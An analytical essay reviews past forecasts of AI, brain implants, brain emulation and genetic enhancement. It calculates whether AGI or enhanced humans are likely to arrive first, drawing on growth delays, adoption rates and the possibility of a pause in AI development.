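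In 1960 Licklider cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He thought this left about five years to develop a partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

Licklider's five-year estimate was about right for a first demonstration. By 1965 researchers at MIT were working directly with a shared computer from their own terminals, but most office workers had nothing similar until the 1980s. His 1980 date for AI was decades too early. As the AI researcher Karpathy (2023) notes in *Licklider 1960*, progress must have felt rapid at the time. One of Licklider's examples, a program called the General Problem Solver, solved only small formal puzzles in practice. The partnership between people and computers has lasted about 60 years so far, which fits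 his forecast of 10 to 500 years, but almost any outcome would have fallen in that range.

I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build a machine far better than people at all intellectual work before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody had built one by then.

The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In a later version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that in 2003 he still found this range reasonable.

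The thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. That model's time horizon was about three and a half minutes, so superhuman intelligence had clearly not arrived. On an ordinary reading, the thirty-year forecast failed. If a larger model of the same kind surpasses people in 2029, Vinge's defenders could still say that the "technological means" existed in 2023. The range ending in 2030 is still open, and some current forecasts of AI fall within it.

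Vinge was less successful at ranking the routes to superhuman intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. AI has since advanced much further than implants or genetics. The later version did advise watching for progress in applying biological ideas to massively parallel computers, which fairly describes today's neural networks.

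### Kurzweil on implants and AI

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made forecasts about both brains and AI by assuming that exponential growth would continue. *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's 1999 review of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, lists his prediction that in the 2020s "most people will have neural implants" to improve their senses, memory, thinking and creativity. For this to come true, more than four billion people would need implants by the end of 2029. The forecast has effectively failed, because the total is probably one or two million even including cochlear implants and the electrodes that treat Parkinson's disease, and those devices restore lost functions.

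Kurzweil also expected that scanning an entire human brain would be possible by 2025 at the latest. Hospital scanners could already do this coarsely in 1999, so he must have meant a scan detailed enough to copy how the brain works. Nobody has scanned even a mouse brain in that much detail.

Kurzweil's forecast for AI has held up better. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a particular character. The judges took the AI for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil also has a $20,000 bet on the 2029 date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which remains open because its rules require two-hour interviews. He expected engineers to succeed by scanning the brain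 and building a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, but language models learned from text instead. Being right about 2029 would therefore do little to support his reasoning.

Kurzweil still forecasts AGI for 2029, according to NAB Amplify, but now expects sufficiently fast connections inside the brain by the 2030s. His implant forecast has therefore slipped by about a decade. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that aims to link brains to computers without surgery. The company is still experimenting on mice, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

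Estimates of Kurzweil's overall accuracy vary widely. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed his own 147 predictions for 2009. His supporters often say that 86% of his predictions came true, counting 115 as correct and 12 as nearly correct. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Luu checked a Wikipedia list that one of these supporters had cited and found that 7% of the predictions on it were accurate. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers graded 105 of his statements about 2019 and rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, with the rest undecided.

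The graders used different lists, and many of Kurzweil's predictions are vague. One was that computers would be "largely invisible" by 2019, which is true of thermostat chips but not of laptops. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also describes how hard his predictions are to score.

### Simulated brains, implants and genes

*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, published in 2002 by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce, listed benefits that workshop participants thought new technology could bring within 10 to 20 years. One was "fast, broadband interfaces directly between the human brain and machines", which were supposed to transform factory work and driving. By 2022 only a few dozen paralysed people had used research implants, so the forecast failed.

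The participants also expected people everywhere to have instant access to the information they needed, in a form that suited them. Smartphones had delivered most of this by 2022, but the group's forecast of a link to the brain by the same deadline was wrong. The participants were arguing for a large government research programme, which gave them a reason to be optimistic about everything on the list.

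In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years". By 2015 his group had published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, but a human brain has nearly three million times as many.

Markram also led the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its narrow aims and its management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. Its researchers produced brain atlases, shared computing tools and personalised models that may help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, but did not simulate a human brain. Even the Fudan simulation of 2024 used mostly guessed wiring and could not have given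 a talk.

Estimates of computing costs were also too optimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom's earliest date for running a human brain on a million-dollar computer was about 2019. Schons considers 20,000 GPUs necessary, which would cost $200 million at $10,000 each.

In April 2017 Elon Musk told the blogger Tim Urban that Neuralink's technology was about eight to ten years from being "usable by people with no disability", depending on regulators and on how well it worked in disabled people. That range ends in April 2027, and Neuralink's own target for a healthy person is now around 2030, so Musk's forecast will almost certainly fail. In the same interview he hoped to sell a device for severe brain injuries in about four years, but nearly ten years later Neuralink is not selling any device.

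Musk's shorter-term targets show how the delays built up. In July 2019 he hoped to put an implant in a person by the end of 2020. He later moved the date to 2021, then to 2022. The operation took place in January 2024, 54 months after his first forecast instead of the planned 17. His forecasts were more accurate once the company knew how to do the operation. In January 2025, when three people had implants, he hoped for another 20 or 30 that year. A year later 18 more people had them, slightly short of the low end of his goal.

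In 2017 Facebook announced a project to let people type 100 words a minute by thought, without surgery. Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* reports that the company gave up after deciding that a brain-reading helmet was years away from being a practical way to send texts.

More cautious forecasts have done better. In *Technological Approaches to Human Performance Enhancement*, a review by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Defense, Blumenthal, Hottes and colleagues (2021) thought that uses of AI to enhance people, particularly through implants, were unlikely to have an impact within five years. Five years have now passed since both the research, completed in 2020, and its publication. They were right about implants. However, they also discussed AI systems that help people make decisions without surgery, and chatbots and coding assistants came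 into wide use during those five years.

Blumenthal and colleagues also expected gene editing to take at least ten years to become a reliable way of enhancing people. That is correct so far, though only an early arrival could prove it wrong. They expected devices that support thinking by reading brain activity within five to ten years, a period that ends in 2030 or 2031.

Hsu's 2014 forecast about predicting cognitive ability from DNA was partly right. In 2018, earlier than he had expected, James Lee and colleagues published a study of the DNA and schooling of 1.1 million people, about as many as he had thought necessary. But the resulting polygenic scores explained only about 7–10% of the differences in cognitive ability, less than he had hoped.

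### Recent forecasts of AI

Researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey also forecast when AI would outperform people at particular tasks. Their median dates were 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing school essays and 2027 for driving a truck. The translation date was about right. The essay date was probably a few years too late, since ChatGPT was already writing passable essays in late 2022. The truck date may prove too early. Driverless trucks have carried freight on some Texas routes since 2025, but AI does not yet drive trucks better than people in general.

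In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a test of mathematics competition problems. Their median forecast for June 2022 was 13%, but a Google model had scored 50% by the end of that month.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same kind of error in a tournament it held in 2022. Participants forecast what AI would achieve by 2025, and the table shows the probabilities they gave to AI doing as well as it did.

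| Result reached by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results reflect rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

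The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was wrong in the opposite direction, forecasting faster progress than occurred. It predicted that the best AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the middle of that year, but the best score was about 75%. In February 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as forecast, though most of its less precise predictions were on schedule. Although the project was grading its own work, the assessment is believable because it was unflattering.

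In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, this would take 35 months and happen in about March 2028. But the forecasters' most recent date for a superhuman AI researcher is 2027, which again matches the original scenario.

### Brain forecasts too early, AI forecasts too late?

The claim that people underestimate AI fits test results from the past decade, but not the longer history of AI forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, starting with the Dartmouth conference of 1956. The conference's organisers had proposed that in one summer, ten scientists could make a significant advance in getting machines to use language, think abstractly or improve themselves. Like Good and the Air Force group,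 the organisers were much too optimistic.

Recent forecasts about whole jobs have also been too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would be better at reading scans. AI became good at many scan-reading tasks, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

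Some biological work has gone faster than planned. Scientists intended to finish the Human Genome Project in 2005 but declared it complete in 2003. Laboratories could automate DNA reading and repeat it millions of times.

These cases suggest that forecast errors depend more on the kind of task than on whether the technology involves brains or AI. Predicted dates tend to be too late for tasks that researchers can repeat quickly and check automatically, such as solving mathematics problems. They tend to be too early when success depends on surgery, regulators or the way people work together, all of which affect brain implants. Luu found that accurate forecasters usually knew their subject deeply, while poor ones applied one big idea to everything. But expertise does not guarantee accuracy. Markram knew a great deal about neurons, and Hinton about neural networks, yet both made forecasts that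 proved wrong.

The choice of which forecasts to check also affects the pattern. Suppose 100 neuroscientists in 2009 had given dates for a simulated human brain that were right on average. The ten earliest dates would still have been too early, and the press would have reported those. Luu tried to avoid this problem by starting with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, all of whom had poor records. He then chose more accurate forecasters from memory for comparison, and acknowledges this could have biased the results. Wikipedia's list also favours people who became famous for bold claims.

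Even a complete list of forecasts would have a further bias, because until a technology arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong. A 2009 forecast that human brain emulation would come in 2300 may be centuries too late, but nobody can show that yet. No method has strongly amplified human intelligence, so every failed forecast of it is bound to look too optimistic. AI has already passed many specific tests, so forecasts about those tests can be shown to be too early or too late.

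A fairer comparison would use forecasts of smaller steps in brain research, collected in advance from a whole group. The 2024 survey of neuroscientists is a start, but its earliest median date, for a 10% chance of an emulated roundworm, is 2035.

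## Calculations of delay, and which technology would come first

Part of the wait for an enhanced adult can be calculated. A child takes about two decades to grow up, and the time a new procedure takes to spread can be roughly estimated from the history of earlier medical technologies. AI doesn't require waiting for a child to grow up, and a company can release a new model to millions of people in a day. This difference is the main reason to expect AGI before strongly enhanced people.

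### The time a child takes to grow up

A child must be conceived by about April 2028 to be 22 by the end of 2050, or by April 2030 if 20 is old enough. Embryo selection is the only genetic method likely to be available by then, and it adds only a few IQ points.

| Method becomes usable | First child born | Child turns 22 | Child turns 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2027 | 2049 | 2054 |
| 2035 | 2036 | 2058 | 2063 |
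| 2045 | 2046 | 2068 | 2073 |

In *New cause area*, a March 2026 post, tsvibt asks philanthropists to fund enhancement. A critic in the comments allows 20 to 25 years before an enhanced child does research, but tsvibt prefers 15 to 20, because John von Neumann was already contributing to mathematics at about 20. By these estimates, children born in 2036 would start research between 2051 and 2061, so a genetic method that becomes usable in 2035 would not produce adult researchers before mid-century.

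### From the first patient to wide use

Three earlier technologies give an idea of how long the later stages take. Deep brain stimulation, the least familiar of them, uses permanent electrodes to reduce tremor and other symptoms of Parkinson's disease.

| Technology | First human use | US milestone | Later spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | First birth in 1978 | First US birth in 1981 | About 1% of US births in 2001, 2.6% in 2023 |
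| Cochlear implant | 1957 | Approval in 1984 | About a million devices worldwide by 2022 |
| Deep brain stimulation | 1987 | Approval in 1997 | About 160,000 patients worldwide by 2019 |

The implants took 10 and 27 years from the first patient to American approval. In 2004, BrainGate's first patient received an implant that reads intended movements, and 22 years later the FDA has not approved any such implant for permanent use. If Neuralink meets its target of implanting a healthy person in 2030, delays of 10 or 27 years would put approval for healthy people in 2040 or 2057.

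Approval does not guarantee wide use. Probably fewer than one in ten of the American adults who could benefit from a cochlear implant has one. Laser eye surgery is a more encouraging example for implant makers. By 2000, about a decade after the first LASIK operations, American surgeons were doing more than a million procedures a year on people who could have worn glasses. But that operation takes minutes, leaves nothing in the body and improves the patient's sight by the next day.

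IVF is the closest comparison for a genetic method, and it took 23 years to reach 1% of American births. If a stronger method produced its first child in 2036 and spread at the same rate, it would reach 1% in 2059, and the children born that year would turn 22 in 2081.

Slow adoption matters even to tsvibt, who cares most about the top of the intelligence range. After ten standard deviations of selection, only about one child in 20,000 would reach seven standard deviations above the mean, so a thousand such people would require 20 million selected children. If parents used the method for 1% of the world's roughly 130 million births a year, reaching that number would take about 15 years. A better polygenic score would shorten the time considerably.

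### Public attitudes

In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad. About 20% said they would want one themselves. Yet 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people move. In a 2016 Pew survey, 32% had wanted an implant to improve their concentration and thinking, but the question was worded differently, so the fall to 20% may not be real.

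Embryo selection is less unpopular. In a survey published in 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked Americans about several ways to raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 university from 3% to 5%. About 38% said they would probably screen embryos if they were already using IVF, and 28% would probably edit them, while 68% would probably pay for a course to prepare for the entrance test. In a 2024 survey by Rémy Furrer and colleagues, about 77% approved of screening embryos for physical illnesses, but only 36% approved of it for behavioural traits, which included intelligence.

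A technology doesn't need majority support to spread. If even a tenth of the 38% followed through, embryo screening would be more common than IVF is now. Opinion can also change quickly once people see results. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought making "test-tube babies" was against God's will. In 1978, after the first healthy IVF baby was born, more than half told Gallup they would use IVF if they could not otherwise have children. Public attitudes therefore seem less of an obstacle than biology, although they could still lead a legislature to ban a method before anyone has used it.

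### The case for AI coming first

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had chosen to work on AI instead of human enhancement because he feared that biology would be too slow and that regulators would not approve experiments on people. He added that even geniuses need years to learn their subject.

He also argued that anyone able to emulate and improve a brain could already have built an AI. Emulating the brain would take far more computing power than the brain uses, and improving it would require understanding in detail how its parts contribute to thought. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a jumbo jet, which is harder than building the jet. The computing part of this argument has held up well. A human emulation would need about 20,000 GPUs, while one running copy of a leading AI model needs perhaps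 8 to 16.

The comparison works less well against genetic selection, which doesn't depend on understanding the brain but still has to wait for the child.

AI developers also have practical advantages. They can test a change to a model within hours or days and discard it if it fails, whereas surgeons must still care for a patient after a failed procedure. AI developers don't need consent from volunteers or, in most countries, a safety trial before release, and the size of their systems isn't limited by the skull. They also have far more money. Four companies planned to spend $725 billion on equipment in 2026, or about $2 billion a day, which would equal Neuralink's entire $650 million funding round of 2025 in about eight hours. Brain emulation probably receives a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

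Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, wrote that nobody knew which path would reach superintelligence first. But he expected attempts at brain emulation to lead to AI that borrowed ideas from the brain before they produced a good emulation of anyone's brain. He also thought machines would overtake humanity sooner if people were enhanced, because enhanced people would make faster progress in computer science. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that most of the paths probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually. Bostrom still preferred that people enhance themselves first, so that more competent people would oversee the transition.

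tsvibt replies that AGI may be much further away than it looks. He thinks current AI gets most of its ability by copying what people have written, and that it still lags behind them in learning from few examples and forming new concepts. This argument was stronger before AI scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose so quickly. Forming a worthwhile new concept is harder to test, and METR's finding that none of the AI-designed tests was useful gives tsvibt some support.

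### A fixed chance of AGI each year

tsvibt has another reply, which works even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, given that it has not arrived yet. If that chance is p, the probability that AGI has still not arrived after n years is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a child born now has a 32% chance (0.95²²) of reaching 22 before it arrives.

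Suppose that, 50 years from now, enhanced people would work out how to make AGI safe, and that more funding would let them do it in 40 years. The earlier date matters only if AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50. The probability of that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, which is 12.9% − 7.7%, or about 5%.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Half the probability falls within | No AGI after 22 years | AGI between years 40 and 50 |
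|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 64% | 8% |
| 5% | 14 years | 32% | 5% |
| 10% | 7 years | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.7% | 0.01% |

tsvibt believes that AGI would kill everyone if it came before anyone knew how to make it safe, so he regards even one percentage point as a large benefit. The 10% row roughly matches Metaculus's forecast of 2032 for general AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are close to the 2% row. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates would be below the last row, where the benefit almost disappears.

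None of these rates is tsvibt's own forecast. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years. A 5% yearly chance implies 40–54% over the same period.

*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) gives a more detailed version. In its model, enhanced people contribute nothing for the first 20 years after the method exists. They then work through ten successive stages of research, each taking two years on average. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 15 lowers it by 1.8. With a 10% yearly chance, having it in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk by 0.4 points.

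The model assumes that AGI without a solution is certain to be disastrous and that enhanced people would almost certainly find a solution within 50 years. tsvibt says both probabilities should be lower to allow for doubt, and concedes that speeding up enhancement by five or ten years may not be plausible. He also treats the date of AGI as independent of the enhancement programme, although Bostrom's point about computer science suggests it isn't.

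Assuming a constant rate also makes his case look weaker than it is. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of AGI is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. The average is 11%, and a constant 11% would give less than a 1% chance of AGI arriving between years 40 and 50. But averaging the results for 2% and 20% gives about 4%, because at 2% a year AGI may well not have arrived by year 40. People who are unsure how fast AI will develop should therefore give long-term projects more weight than the average rate would justify. That is a reason to fund some work on enhancement, but it doesn't make enhancement likely to come first.

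### Would methods for adults be faster?

Enhancing adults could avoid the 20-year wait. tsvibt says he would probably join a project to do this if it had resources comparable to the Manhattan Project's. Without such a project, he doubts that enhancing adults would be faster than genetics.

His main reason is that geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, while nobody has comparable data on treatments for adult brains. Each attempt needs a volunteer, and its effect might take months or years to show if the person has to develop new habits of thought. Researchers can check safety in animals, but he points out in *New cause area* that they would learn little about creative problem-solving in people from a chimpanzee that became better at fishing for termites.

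Adult brains are also less flexible than children's. Genetic methods have a larger market because the same technology could prevent disease, and many more parents want that than want to raise their children's intelligence.

His objection about data is only partly convincing. A trial would need only about 17 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of one standard deviation, compared with 400 for a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. Finding something that works would take longer than testing it. If researchers needed ten rounds of experiments and each took two years, they would finish in the late 2040s.

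Critics answer that genetic methods are certain to be slow, while methods for adults only might be. One reader of tsvibt's overview thinks AGI may be zero to three generations away, which makes a method that takes a generation a poor bet. However, the same reader expects a newly enhanced adult to need about ten years to master a new field, which removes about half the advantage over a child.

Others doubt both routes. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thinks that genetic methods matter only if AI takes decades, and that implants are unlikely to produce large gains because much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development. The 2023 essay proposing gene editing for adults had two writers, one of whom now calls it much too optimistic and says the proposal would need major breakthroughs in editing and delivery.

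### Whether AI could shorten the biological delays

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If so, AI might come first and bring enhancement soon afterwards. A critic of *New cause area* recommends building safe AI first and using it to help develop enhancement. tsvibt objects that nobody is close to knowing how to make such an AI safe, which is why he wants enhanced people.

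Amodei accepted that some steps would remain slow, since cells and animals grow at their own speed and trials take time. How much these steps limit the speedup from AI depends on how much of a project's time they take up. Suppose a strong genetic method needs 48 more years: 20 for laboratory research, five to raise a generation of monkeys and check their health, and 23 for a pregnancy and a child's growth to age 22. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the total would fall to 30 years, and infinitely fast research would reduce it only to 28.

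If AGI arrived in 2030 and work began at once, the first strongly enhanced people would turn 22 around 2060. AI would speed up methods for adults much more, because nearly all of their delay is research and testing. Even if tsvibt is right that genetics is the faster route today, the order could reverse once AI does most of the research.

Brain emulation might come sooner still. AI much better than any human researcher could trace neurons and design experiments at little cost, but some physical steps would remain:

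| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons and synapses change, using cells that take one to three months to mature | 3–12 months |
| Scan a mouse brain, emulate it and compare it with the living animal | 2–4 months |
| Prepare and scan a human brain | 2–4 months |

The steps have to follow one another, so the total is 7 to 20 months, though these durations are guesses. Seven months would be possible only if everything worked the first time and someone had already spent about $10 billion on equipment. A year or more after AGI is more realistic, and careful researchers would want to test monkeys too. By then AI would be doing the same mental work for much less money, so an emulation would be useful mainly to people who wanted a particular human mind.

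### If AI development slows down

A long slowdown could change which technology comes first, for example if governments stopped all progress towards AGI for a time. If a genetic method became usable in 2035, the first children born using it would turn 22 in 2058.

| Yearly chance of AGI when work is allowed | No pause | 10-year pause | 20-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 32% | 54% |
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 28% |

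The figures are the chances that AGI will not have arrived by 2058. Even with the lower yearly chance, a complete halt would have to last nearly 20 years for the enhanced adults to be more likely than not to come first.

Few proposals involve a delay that long. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Bostrom's recent analysis finds that the best delay before launching superintelligence is usually between a few months and several years. He gives weight to the people who would die during a longer wait but whom superintelligence might have saved. tsvibt gives more weight to the risk of extinction, so he would accept a much longer pause. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), he notes that Yudkowsky now sees enhancement as a main way out of the danger, provided that people first delay AGI. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected enhancement to come too late to help.

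No pause in AI development would be complete in practice. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which tsvibt collects arguments against his own position, points out that governments can detect huge data centres but not theoretical work on ordinary computers. A ban might therefore reduce the yearly chance of AGI without bringing it to zero. Enhanced people would be especially good at this theoretical work, and AI companies might hurry if they expected enhanced people to stop them.

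tsvibt hopes for the opposite effect, in which a visible path to more brilliant people weakens the case for taking risks with AGI. Someone who expects a generation of brilliant doctors to cure cancer has less reason to gamble on a machine. A commenter on *New cause area* replies that companies are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and to arrive sooner. The commenter seems right about the next few decades, when enhanced children would still be too young to cure anything.

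A slowdown in AI could also delay biological research if it took away the AI tools that biologists use. It would favour enhancement most if governments restricted general-purpose models but allowed specialised ones, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins.
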